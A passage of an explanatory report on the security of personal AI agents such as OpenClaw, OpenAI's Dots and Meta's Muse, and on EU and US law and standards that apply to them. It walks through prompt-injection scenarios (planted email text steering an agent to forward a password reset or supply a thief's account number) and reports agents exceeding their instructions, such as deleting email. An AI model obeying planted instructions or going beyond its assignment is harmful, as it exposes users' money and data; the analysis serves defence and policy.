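An optional feature goes further by giving a command a meaningless placeholder instead of the key. The gateway swaps in the real key only when the command contacts a web address the user has approved. A planted instruction might still get the agent to misuse the service at that address, but it could not simply have the agent print the key and send it to a stranger. According to OpenClaw, users have to turn this feature on and approve at least one address for each key.

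The secret store is unencrypted and relies on the computer's file permissions. Other accounts on the same machine should not be able to open it, but malware running as the user probably could. Encryption would help if someone stole a backup, but less against malware that could also get the decryption key. Auth0, which sells login services, argues that the real fix is delegation, which gives an agent limited permission to act instead of the user's full credentials. Auth0 has a commercial interest in that answer, but the reasoning is sound, because a thief can do less with limited permission than with full credentials.

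### Why ordinary users keep the defaults

Zheng and colleagues identify three reasons why non-technical users may not use a safeguard: they may not understand the danger, may not know which setting addresses it, or may lack the skill to change it. All three apply to OpenClaw's sandbox. Someone who wants help with school emails has little reason to know what a container image is or how to build one.

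Better instructions can help, but only up to a point. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said OpenClaw tries to warn its users, but thought most were unlikely to fully understand such complex problems. CertiK advises non-technical people to wait for a safer version.

The new setup process makes the defaults even more important. OpenClaw removed or simplified many settings and moved the rest out of the first installation so that people could start talking to their agent sooner. This is sensible design and will probably attract more people who have never run a server, but fewer users will see a security setting before they connect their email.

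A reasonable argument for leaving the sandbox off is that people install OpenClaw because it can use their files and programs, so a default that blocked this would make the agent seem broken. Some users would then turn off every restriction at once. The researcher in Fortune called this the "fundamental tension", since more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. OpenClaw could ease the tension by installing a working sandbox with the agent and asking for access to a folder when a task first needs it.

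### The missing numbers

Estimating the risk of running OpenClaw requires knowing how many people use it and how many of them have been harmed, and neither number is available. The scans count machines that might be at risk, the ClawHub research counts harmful products, and the public incidents are a small number of individual accounts.

Harm is difficult to count because victims may not notice that a key has been stolen. If a criminal uses the key months later, the victim may blame the service it belongs to without suspecting OpenClaw. ClawHub could make harm easier to estimate by publishing how many downloads each malicious skill had before its removal. Those figures would still overstate the number of victims, since some downloads would come from researchers and automated programs.

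The number of users is also hard to find, and without it a count of victims can't be turned into a rate. A thousand victims would be 10% of 10,000 users but 0.1% of a million. OpenClaw collects anonymous usage statistics only from people who opt in, and one person can run several installations. GitHub stars are a bad substitute because people can star a project without installing it and rarely remove the star when they stop using it. By August, TechSpot was describing a smaller and more committed group of users, although the project had far more stars than in February.

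## Laws and technical standards that apply to personal agents

Nobody knows how many people personal agents have harmed, partly because developers have rarely had to report such harm. This began to change in the European Union on September 11, 2026, when the first duties under a new security law took effect. A second law, on compensation for defective products, applies from December 9. The United States relies mostly on general consumer law and voluntary commitments.

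### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, meaning any person or company that develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act applies only if the manufacturer supplies the product in the EU as part of a commercial activity, though the product can be free. Meta launched Muse only in the United States, so the Act would not apply to Muse until Meta offered it in the EU.

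Since September 11, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without permission. Severe incidents include those that could put malicious code on users' machines. Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the event and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notice for an incident. Manufacturers must also tell the affected users.

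These reports go through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each report normally reaches ENISA and a national response team at the same time. The national team passes it to other countries where the product is available, but can delay doing so if spreading the details would be dangerous.

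Many of the flaws described so far would not have triggered a report. Cyera found four flaws in OpenClaw and told the project privately, which is not evidence that criminals had used them. It is less clear how the Act applies to prompt injection. OpenClaw does not accept reports that show only that planted text manipulated the model, but the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A regulator could reasonably decide that this includes an agent's tendency to obey instructions in strangers' emails, whatever the developer's policy.

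The reports are also unlikely to fill the gap in public knowledge soon. ENISA must summarize trends every two years, and its first summary is not due until September 2028. Fixed vulnerabilities will go into a public European database, but the law does not require ENISA to publish how many users each one affected.

From December 11, 2027, companies that break the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The legal duty to report starts 15 months earlier, but the Act's fines do not apply during that period.

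### What the Act will require of the product

Most of the other duties also begin on December 11, 2027. Several concern settings that have caused trouble in OpenClaw. The project may not have to meet these requirements, for reasons explained below, but a company selling a similar agent would.

| Requirement | OpenClaw 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Secure default settings | Requires a login and keeps most strangers out, but leaves the sandbox off |
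| Protection of stored data, for example by encryption | Keeps its secret store unencrypted |
| Automatic security updates by default, where applicable | Leaves users to install updates |
| Measures that limit the damage from an incident | Runs commands directly on the user's machine by default |
| A policy for handling privately reported flaws | Publishes one and accepts private reports |

A manufacturer also has to list the software components in its product and test the product regularly. It must provide security fixes for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where technically feasible, it must release these fixes separately from new features. This would help users who put off updates because an earlier one broke their agent.

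The requirements depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, summarizes guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. Under that guidance, a manufacturer is not allowed to measure risk against its own tolerance or costs, and it may have to change what the product does if it cannot control a risk. This seems to limit how far a company could argue that a sandbox would defeat the purpose of an agent that people install to use their files. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the Act.

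Prompt injection will be the hardest case for the rule that products must go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, because developers know that models sometimes follow instructions planted in the text they read. Taken literally, the rule could keep every agent that reads email off the market. Under the guidance, which treats some risk as unavoidable, a manufacturer may sell a product if it has dealt sufficiently with the remaining risk. There is no agreement yet on what "sufficiently" means for an email agent. It could mean a low attack success rate, a confirmation before every payment, or both.

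In most cases the manufacturer will check its own product. It prepares technical documents, declares that the product complies and adds the CE marking, a symbol found on many goods sold in Europe. The Act has stricter procedures for "important" products, which include password managers, web browsers and smart home assistants. A personal agent may do some of the work of all three, but the guidance classifies products by their core function, so a general agent that also stores passwords probably isn't legally a password manager. A CE marking on an agent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an outside laboratory has tested it.

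National authorities can still demand the documents, buy products under a cover identity to inspect them, and order a recall. The effect of these powers will depend on whether the authorities have staff who can test an agent properly.

### Hosted agents and older products

The Act may not apply to a company that hosts an agent. According to Orrick, the rules cover software that users download, install or otherwise run on their own systems, but usually not software that they only reach over the internet. However, if the user installs a phone app that cannot work without the company's servers, the software on those servers counts as part of the product. An agent could therefore have to meet the full requirements if it is offered through such an app, but not if it is offered only through a web browser.

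Some security law still applies to browser-based agents. NIS2, another EU law, covers medium-sized and large cloud service providers, but it mainly governs how a company protects its systems rather than how it designs each product. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports the opposite complaint from an industry coalition, that some cloud services could face overlapping duties under both laws.

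The Act may also leave out the AI model an agent uses, even though the model's response largely determines whether an attack through a planted email succeeds. The Act covers remote processing only if the manufacturer designed the software or took responsibility for its design. If OpenAI sold an agent with an app in Europe and ran it on its own model, the model would probably count as part of the product, but a model hosted by Anthropic probably would not if a small company sent its users' requests there.

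Products on the market before December 11, 2027 do not have to meet the new design requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. A security fix normally does not count as a substantial modification. A new feature can count if it changes what the product is for or increases the risk, and personal agents seem likely to gain such features quickly. Even then, Orrick notes, the manufacturer would not have to make the whole product comply. The reporting duties already cover older products, modified or not.

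### Compensation for damage

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The EU corrected the wording in May to include December 9 itself.

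The directive treats software as a product. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the lawmakers' explanation of the text, states that this includes software supplied as an online service and that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The liability rules can therefore cover a hosted agent that the Cyber Resilience Act does not.

The directive covers a limited range of harm, and several of the worst things an agent can do to its user are missing.

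| What happens because of a defect | Can the person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes private photos or emails | Yes, for losses from the destroyed data |
| The agent deletes files used for work | No |
| A thief uses a stolen password to empty a bank account | No, because lost money alone does not count |
| A stranger reads private messages but leaves them intact | Generally no, though data protection law may help |
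| Somebody else loses a place in a gym class | No |

The directive also covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to most personal property. Anyone who suffers such damage can claim compensation, even if they never bought or used the agent. But the directive does little about what people mostly worry about with personal agents, which is that they will leak their information or lose their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses from its AI agent. A company cannot exclude liability by contract for damage that the directive covers, but this protection does not extend to purely financial losses.

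For covered harm, the rules favor the injured person in several ways. A court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which matters with hosted agents because the company has most of the logs. If the case is too technically complex to prove fully, the court can presume a defect once the person shows that one is likely. A company that could have supplied a necessary security update but did not can be liable for the resulting harm. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability.

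The user's own fault can reduce the developer's liability, which could lead to major disputes over default settings. Suppose an agent deletes a family's photos after reading a malicious email, and a sandbox would have prevented this. The company might blame the user for leaving the sandbox off. The user could reply that ordinary people cannot be expected to build a container image, and that the unsafe default was itself the defect. The user will have a stronger case once the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements apply, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage is presumed defective.

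A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so each country has to pass its own law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on December 4, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had yet to put a bill before parliament. People harmed by the same product could therefore have different rights for a time, depending on where they live.

The EU once planned to go further with an AI Liability Directive, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. After recent incidents with AI agents revived calls for new rules, Jahangir (2026) spoke with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* There is no agreement on new rules yet. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) described a split among lawmakers in October.

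### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates agents mainly according to how people use them. An agent that an employer uses to screen job applicants is "high-risk", and its provider must meet requirements on matters such as human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An assistant that sorts private email is not high-risk merely because it can act on its own. Developers must also design systems that deal directly with people to let them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule is relevant when an agent answers a colleague's email in the user's name.

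The EU AI Act places separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, with stricter duties for suppliers of the most capable models. These duties stay with the supplier, so OpenClaw does not take on Anthropic's duties by sending a request to Claude. The Act also exempts much free and open-source software unless it has a high-risk, prohibited or transparency-related use. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The duties take effect in stages.

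A high-risk agent that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's standards. The Commission has said it may publish more guidance on the overlap. For an ordinary personal agent, which is not high-risk, the Cyber Resilience Act will usually be the more relevant law on passwords, updates and default settings.

### One agent and three suppliers

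Different suppliers of the same software can have very different duties. In a hypothetical case, a volunteer publishes an open-source agent for free, a foundation supports it, and a company sells it to people in Europe as a hosted service with a phone app. The company's version goes on sale on December 10, 2026. Five days later, all three learn that criminals have been using a flaw in the login system to delete users' private photos.

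The volunteer has no duty to report the attack. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover free software that its developer does not monetize, and a donation link does not normally change this. Charging for the software would bring it under the Act, and so could requiring personal data as a condition of use, unless the only purpose was to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. The volunteer may still report the attack and would be wise to warn users. Nobody can claim compensation from the volunteer under the liability directive.

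The foundation is probably an "open-source software steward", the Act's term for an organization that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. The European Commission describes the rules for stewards as "light-touch". Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain events, but they cannot be fined.

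The foundation in the example does not have to report yet either, because the article that gives stewards their duties does not apply until December 2027. ENISA's page accordingly describes stewards as using the platform "once applicable". NCSC Ireland's official notice, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, is confusing on this point because it tells "all entities" to report from September 2026.

As a manufacturer, the company has to act at once. If it learns of the attack at noon on December 15, it must send a first warning by noon on December 16 and a fuller notice by noon on December 18. If it releases a fix on December 20, the final report is due by January 3. It must also tell affected customers. Customers who lost private photos can claim compensation once their country has put the directive into law, even though the faulty code came from the volunteer.

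| | Volunteer | Foundation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal role | None | Steward | Manufacturer |
| Reporting of exploited flaws | Voluntary | Required from December 2027 | Required since September 2026 |
| Other security duties from December 2027 | None | Security policy and cooperation | Full product requirements |
| Fines from December 2027 | None | None | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
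| Liability for deleted private photos | No | Generally no | Yes |

OpenClaw has moved from the first column toward the second. Steinberger began as an individual giving away free software. The OpenClaw foundation now looks much like a steward, since Nvidia and Microsoft build products with the software and OpenAI helps pay for its development. Money from those companies does not by itself make the foundation a manufacturer. If the foundation began selling its own version, it would be the manufacturer of that version and could remain the steward of the free one. Hosting other people's skills would not by itself make ClawHub a distributor.

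This division of duties is sensible in some ways. Full product requirements might have deterred Steinberger from publishing a hobby project. A company that earns money from the software can better afford to test it. From December 2027, the company will have to check the open-source parts it uses, report flaws to their maintainers and share any fixes it writes, which could help volunteer projects a lot.

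The European rules give the least protection to people who run the free version of OpenClaw on their own computers, even though these users have to manage their own settings and updates. A steward must have a security policy that encourages secure development, but does not have to turn on a sandbox by default. The rules will therefore affect companies that sell agents based on OpenClaw more than they affect OpenClaw's own defaults.

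### The United States

The main American law that already covers personal agents is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A company that advertises a "secure" agent needs a reasonable basis for the claim. The FTC could ask a company to justify a claim like the one in ai.com's advertisement for a "secure" OpenClaw.

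Even without a false claim, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. An unsafe default might meet this test if ordinary users could not be expected to understand or change it. The company would probably answer that the agent's broad access also makes it useful. The law does not list required settings, so this would have to be argued case by case, usually after people had been harmed.

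The FTC also has little authority over genuine nonprofits, probably including OpenClaw's foundation, but it can act against a company that sells an agent based on the same code. European law leads to a similar result on a different legal basis.

In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open protocols, and agents that work securely on their users' behalf. NIST is a government agency that many companies look to for security advice, but it does not regulate them.

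According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST began the initiative with a request for comments, due March 9, on how attackers could exploit agents and how developers could test, monitor and restrain them. A separate paper, open for comment until April 2, covered how to identify an agent and limit its permissions. NIST also planned meetings in April on what was keeping banks, hospitals and schools from using AI.

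None of this required anyone to change a product, but NIST's work can still become important if large customers or regulators adopt it, as they have with its earlier guidance. Its questions cover several weaknesses seen in OpenClaw, including excessive permissions and poor records of what an agent did. However, the identity paper was about businesses, where an IT department can manage each agent's permissions. A person running an agent on a home laptop has no IT department, so a standard for companies may need simpler defaults before it is much use to them.

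The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments with deadlines for AI companies to hire outside auditors and establish internal controls. These measures could improve how companies make decisions about safety, but an audit of procedures, like a SOC 2 report, does not have to test whether a company's agent obeys instructions planted in an email. The audits will tell users of personal agents more if they cover finished products as well as models and management. Apart from some state laws on reporting AI incidents, the United States has little that resembles Europe's fixed reporting deadlines.

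### Standards for connecting and standards for safety

Developers use the word "standard" for both connection standards and safety standards. A connection standard defines a shared format that lets an agent and a website exchange requests, but an agent can follow it perfectly and still be dangerous. A safety standard sets out what an agent must do, or must be unable to do, to protect people.

In the password-reset theft, for example, the agent's forwarding request was valid and properly formed. A better connection standard could have made that request faster and more reliable, but it would not have helped prevent the theft unless it also limited what the agent could request or required the user to approve the request.

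The Personal Agent Protocol followed in October 2026, after Amazon had blocked Meta's agent Muse. Disputes like this give developers a strong reason to agree on how agents and websites should interact, because an agent that cannot use major shops is much less useful. But a website's decision to admit an agent is not evidence that the agent is safe for its user, because a shop can have commercial reasons to block a secure agent or admit an insecure one.

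PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that rival AI companies were cooperating on protocols to let agents communicate. These protocols may reduce the number of awkward custom connections, a common source of flaws in OpenClaw. They could also help an attack spread, since an agent that can talk to many others can pass a malicious instruction to all of them.

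The two kinds of standard overlap on identity and permission. A protocol could identify a website's visitor as an agent, name the person the agent works for, and carry a permission for only one task. With this, the Australian gym could have refused an agent's request to cancel somebody else's booking. A shop could let an agent spend $50 but not $5,000. These limits would work even if someone had tricked the model, as long as the shop enforced them and the agent could not change them.

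The best-known voluntary standard that covers only safety is a list of ten risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. The risks include attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of tools, malicious components and poisoned memory. All four have appeared in tests or real use of OpenClaw. The list is a good starting point for a developer's review, but it doesn't define what counts as passing, and a company can say it follows the list without anyone having checked.

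Certification could provide that check. The Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary programs in which developers, users or others assess the security of open-source software. A company that builds on OpenClaw could pay for such an assessment and publish the result. To be useful for agents, the assessment would have to include attacks on the model as well as a search for ordinary flaws. It would also have to be repeated after a change of model or a major update, because either can change the result.

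PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry organization for testing and auditing, but that developers disagreed about who should evaluate models and how often. It compared their task with that of the payments industry, which turned a broad question about trust into testable technical requirements. The comparison is helpful, though a payment terminal is much more predictable than an agent that reads content from strangers.

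### Binding rules now or technical standards first

One argument for binding rules is that most buyers cannot tell whether an agent checks a sender's permanent account number or only a name that anyone could adopt, so a company that builds the safer check may gain few customers from it. Another is that some of the harm from insecure agents falls on people who never chose the product, such as the person who lost a place at the gym.

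Developers can fix many of the known problems without a new standard for AI agents, by checking permanent account numbers, requiring a login, encrypting stored passwords and warning users about an attack. Stanciuc reports that one Green member of the European Parliament argued for liability by saying: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

There is a good argument for delaying legislation on prompt injection, because there is no agreed way to measure it and results for the same model vary enormously between tests. A law that limited the attack success rate to 5% would mean almost nothing unless it also specified the test, and companies would then have a strong incentive to prepare for that test and neglect other attacks.

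A detailed rule could also lock in a weak defense. It might well require agents to mark outside text as untrusted, which barely helped against the adaptive attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran. Companies might then spend money proving that they had added the markers instead of limiting what the agent could do. The trade in security certificates suggests that this is a real risk. OpenAI or Meta would also bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small competitor.

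Waiting is also risky, because people are already connecting agents to their email and bank accounts. If the companies that sell agents write most of the standards, they may also be slow to add requirements that make their products less convenient. Gunter Ollmann, technology chief at the security company Cobalt, welcomed NIST's initiative but told SiliconANGLE that "standards alone will not prevent abuse". He wanted continuous testing under attack conditions to develop alongside them. Cobalt sells such testing, but his advice is consistent with the evidence that attackers adapt.

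Lawmakers should probably make some duties binding now and leave others, such as a limit on the attack success rate, until there are good tests. They already know enough to require security updates, prompt reports of attacks, safe default settings and compensation when a defect destroys someone's data. They could also require agents to get the user's approval before actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments or permanent deletion, although people who are asked too often would learn to click "yes" without reading.

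The European Union has largely fixed the deadline first and asked standards bodies to supply the details. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. If no suitable standard for agents exists by the December 2027 deadline, manufacturers will still have to comply, but they will have to defend their own tests, and authorities in different countries may disagree about whether those tests are good enough.

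## The safeguards companies describe for their own personal agents

Until there are agreed tests for personal agents, buyers have to rely heavily on what sellers tell them. OpenAI and Meta have described the safeguards in their hosted agents, Dots and Muse. These descriptions are evidence of what the companies meant to build, but they can be accurate even if a safeguard often fails.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published on launch day, describes a protected workspace for each dot (OpenAI's word for a single agent), secure sign-ins, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. According to Wheatley's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Meta promised that privacy was "built in" to Muse.

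### A separate computer for each agent

A dot works on its own computer in OpenAI's cloud, and its browser runs there too. If it downloads malicious software, that software ends up on the cloud machine, where it can't search the user's laptop for tax returns or saved passwords.

Separating the agent from the user's computer does much less to protect online accounts. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. An agent running in the cloud can delete a user's email just as one running on a laptop can, so Summer Yue's runaway agent could have done the same damage from OpenAI's cloud.

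Muse's virtual machine holds both the agent and the user's data, Ortutay reports. This should keep outsiders and other customers away from the data. It would not by itself protect the data from the agent, which is inside the same machine and might follow instructions that an attacker planted in an email.

OpenAI also says on its developer blog that when it runs agents like OpenClaw inside the company, it combines a sandbox with automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, records of what the agents do, and trusted services that control them. OpenClaw's default settings leave the sandbox off, so OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, does not rely on them.

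### Passwords and payment cards

Since December 2, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to some websites with the user's saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the process, based on OpenAI's help pages. With the password manager 1Password, the user picks a login, checks the website's address and approves the sign-in. OpenAI says the model never receives the password. Users can also type a password into a special form that sends it to the browser but not to the model.

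Keeping passwords from the model strongly protects against one kind of theft, because no planted instruction can get a model to repeat a password it was never given. It does not protect passwords that users paste into the chat or leave in a document.

It also does not limit what the dot can do once it is signed in. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session. During that time, a thief who can give the dot instructions does not need the password. In its guidance for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warned that signing the agent in to websites could give it access to emails, files and account settings.

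The companies handle payment cards differently. Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that issues a new card number for each purchase. The agent never gets the user's real card details, and a criminal who steals the number after the purchase cannot use it. But a single-use number does not stop the agent from buying the wrong thing or paying a dishonest seller. Link also guarantees free returns, which should help with unwanted goods.

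Dots use ChatGPT Wallet to pay at checkout with a saved card, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Wallet Lets Dots Pay at Checkout* (2026). The main protection is the user's approval of the purchase.

### Rules, approvals and a second check

When nobody is using a dot, it looks through connected apps for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes how OpenAI restricts this background work to read-only tools. An early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication and prepared the invoice, but sent it only after he approved.

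Read-only tools prevent a planted email from immediately causing a payment or deletion. But the agent still reads the email and could carry a false claim from it into a later task that gives the agent more power. If the tools can open web pages, a manipulated agent might also leak private information by including it in the web address it requests.

OpenAI says dots are also designed to ask for approval before sensitive actions such as a payment or a booking, and that the user has to take over for the most sensitive steps, "like changing a password or transferring money". A separate setting for website access has three choices. "Always ask" makes the dot get permission before it opens each new site, and OpenAI does not recommend "Always allow".

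An approval request is a weaker safeguard when the information in it is wrong. If the agent has misunderstood an email, its summary will probably contain the same mistake, and the user may approve the request without opening the original.

Custom Rules let users set preferences for what a dot may do. Their reliability depends on where the software enforces them. A rule given to the model only as text can get lost, as Yue's instruction did, but a spending limit enforced in ordinary code would still apply.

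The separate check looks at an action before the dot carries it out. It is useful if it fails for different reasons than the agent does. If planted text fools the agent 1% of the time, the check misses 10% of bad actions, and those failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets past both. But if everything that fools the agent also fools the check, one in 100 still gets through. The danger is greatest when both rely on similar models that read the same text.

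OpenAI says in its help pages that its defenses against malicious instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

### Records, memory and deletion

An Activity view lists a dot's current and past actions, and users can select a task to see each step. It arrived on December 2, more than two months after the launch. The record can help a user notice a bad payment in time to call the bank, but it can't prevent one. Xcelcor advises checking it once a week, which may be too late to stop a transfer.

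Users can pause or delete a dot, and they can sign it out of a website by clearing that site's cookies. But OpenAI says that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's memory setting stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories, but it doesn't erase memories the dot already has.

This is a weakness because, in the attack tests on OpenClaw, agents often saved planted instructions and obeyed them later. An OpenClaw user can at least open the memory file and remove a suspicious line. A user who suspects that a dot has saved a planted instruction cannot check for it, and may have to delete the dot and start again.

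### Paying a bill that arrives by email

Suppose a user has connected an email account to a dot and asked it to track household bills. A thief sends an email that seems to come from the electricity company and asks for $140 by Friday. Hidden text in the email tells AI assistants that the company has changed its bank details and that the customer already knows.

| Step | Who or what decides | What the planted text could still do |
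|---|---|---|
| The dot reads the email in the background | Software allows only read-only tools | Make the bill seem genuine |
| The dot suggests paying | The user accepts or declines | Influence the amount, deadline and explanation the user sees |
| The dot opens a website | The user, if the setting is "Always ask" | Send the dot to a lookalike site |
| The dot signs in | The user checks the address and approves a login | Very little, if the user checks carefully |
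| The software reviews the payment | The user's rules and OpenAI's separate check | Make the payment look routine |
| The user pays by card | The user approves the purchase | Supply a false amount or payee |
| The user pays by bank transfer | The user takes over and sends the money | Supply the thief's account number |
| The dot records the task | Software lists the steps for the user to read | Stay in the dot's memory |

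The safeguards work well if the dot goes to the electricity company's real website. The user approves the sign-in, the site shows the true balance, and the bank details in the email no longer matter. If the balance is zero, the user will probably realize the email was fake.

OpenAI requires the user to take over for the bank transfer, so the dot cannot send the money itself. But the user may copy the account number from the dot's summary, and the dot got that number from the thief. The thief would then receive $140 even though every safeguard had worked as OpenAI describes. People fell for false invoices long before AI agents existed, but a summary can leave out clues, such as an odd sender address, that might have made them suspicious.

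A better design would take the payee's details from somewhere the email cannot change. For example, the software could compare the account number with the one from last month's payment and warn the user if they differ.

The thief could also ignore the bill and try the password-reset theft described at the start. The rule that users must change passwords themselves would not stop it, because the thief requests the reset from another computer and needs the dot only to forward an email. The user's safety would depend on whether OpenAI's software treats forwarding that email as a sensitive action.

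### How the products compare

OpenClaw is a useful comparison because its settings and flaws are public. The table compares its current version with Dots and Muse as their companies describe them.

| | Dots | Muse | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Own cloud computer and browser | Own virtual machine, which also holds the user's data | User's own machine, with the sandbox off |
| Credentials | The model does not see passwords approved through 1Password | Single-use card numbers; passwords unclear | Unencrypted store; users can turn on placeholders for keys |
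| Confirmation | Asks before payments and bookings; user takes over transfers | Unclear | Depends on the access level of the session |
| Default permissions | Read-only in background work | Unclear | Existing sessions keep their earlier permissions |
| Published test results | 19.7% of runs in one test flagged for exceeding the assignment | Unclear | Cites attack success rates for models |
| Outside testing | Unclear | Unclear | Trail of Bits audit and university studies |
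| Who bears the loss | Unclear | Free returns through Link; otherwise unclear | Usually the user |

Dots and Muse are better designed for isolation than OpenClaw, but OpenClaw has better public evidence. Buyers should ask OpenAI and Meta about the entries marked "unclear", especially those about outside testing.

*Dots har kommit till Sverige* (2026), a Swedish Techkoll article written by AI with human review, attributes the 19.7% figure to OpenAI's own tests, in which dots were given many tasks in a row. The figure is the share of runs flagged because an agent exceeded its instructions, so it isn't comparable to an attack success rate. Nearly a fifth is a high share, but a flagged run could involve anything from an unnecessary search to an unwanted purchase. The figure is consistent with the incidents involving Yue's email and the Australian gym.

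Techkoll also reports that early testers found dots helpful with material they controlled, but that the agents often got stuck on everyday errands on the web. The technology writer Casey Newton estimated that a dot had done two hours of work in an afternoon.

An approval step can affect who pays for a mistake. If a customer approved a payment, the bank and the agent's developer can both argue that the customer authorized it, even if the agent supplied the wrong account number. The European Union's new liability directive would not help the customer in the electricity example, because the loss is purely financial. Approval therefore protects the company as well as the customer, so it matters how clearly the request explains what the customer is approving.

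Dots became available in Sweden on December 2, and people can use them through a phone app, so the reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act probably already apply to OpenAI.

### Whether the companies rushed

In October, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said that leading technology companies had rushed personal agents to market without sufficient security. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data* reports that he saw great commercial value in the agents and would love their help, but did not trust any on sale, including Muse and Dots, with his email, bank details or health records. He worried that an attacker could exploit an agent, or that the agent could "go beyond the scope" of its instructions.

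OpenAI and Meta had argued for their products at launch, before Kovetz's comments. Meta had tested Muse internally under the name Hatch, and employees used it to browse the internet and operate other companies' apps. Wheatley writes that the product had been in development for quite a while. OpenAI said its safeguards would leave important decisions to users.

OpenAI also started with a small audience. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its customers learn how people used Dots. Among individual customers, only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan had access. Wallet followed in November for what Slashdot describes as a limited number of adult Pro subscribers in the United States.

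But the stages were short. OpenAI launched Wallet 45 days after Dots, and 19 days later, on December 2, it extended Wallet to American subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. That same day it opened Dots to Plus subscribers and let them sign in to websites with saved logins. A more cautious company might have given the new sign-in feature to existing users first and seen the results before opening Dots to more people.

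Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's work on Dots, told Ortiz that more efficient models had allowed the company to offer Dots to more people in the December expansion. That reason also had little to do with security, because lower running costs do not make an agent safer. OpenAI may have reviewed its security results as well.

OpenAI first introduced Dots less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot. The delay suggests that the company was willing to hold back a product it considered unsafe. But Dots used GPT-6 Astra, which CBS News reported had come out earlier the same month, so OpenAI had only a few weeks of public use to learn from before it put the model in charge of always-on agents.

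Kovetz is right that the protections are incomplete, and OpenAI's statement about prompt injection supports him. It is harder to establish that either company rushed, because that depends on what its internal tests found and whether it overruled anyone who wanted to wait. Attack success rates for the finished products, measured with safeguards on and against attackers who could adapt, would be much better evidence than the length of the development period.

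Dots offer a partial answer to the argument over Steinberger's hire. His defenders expected OpenAI's agent to have safer defaults than OpenClaw had in February, and by OpenAI's description it does. The hire may not be the reason, since Meta, which did not hire Steinberger, also gave Muse its own machine.

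## Frontier safety frameworks compared, and how outsiders rate them

OpenAI and Meta explained the safeguards in Dots and Muse mostly in launch posts, help pages and statements to reporters. Both companies also have much more formal published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, but these mainly concern the AI models inside their products. A framework sets out which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what safeguards they require. Anthropic introduced the first one in September 2023. Twelve companies had one when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

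### How a framework works

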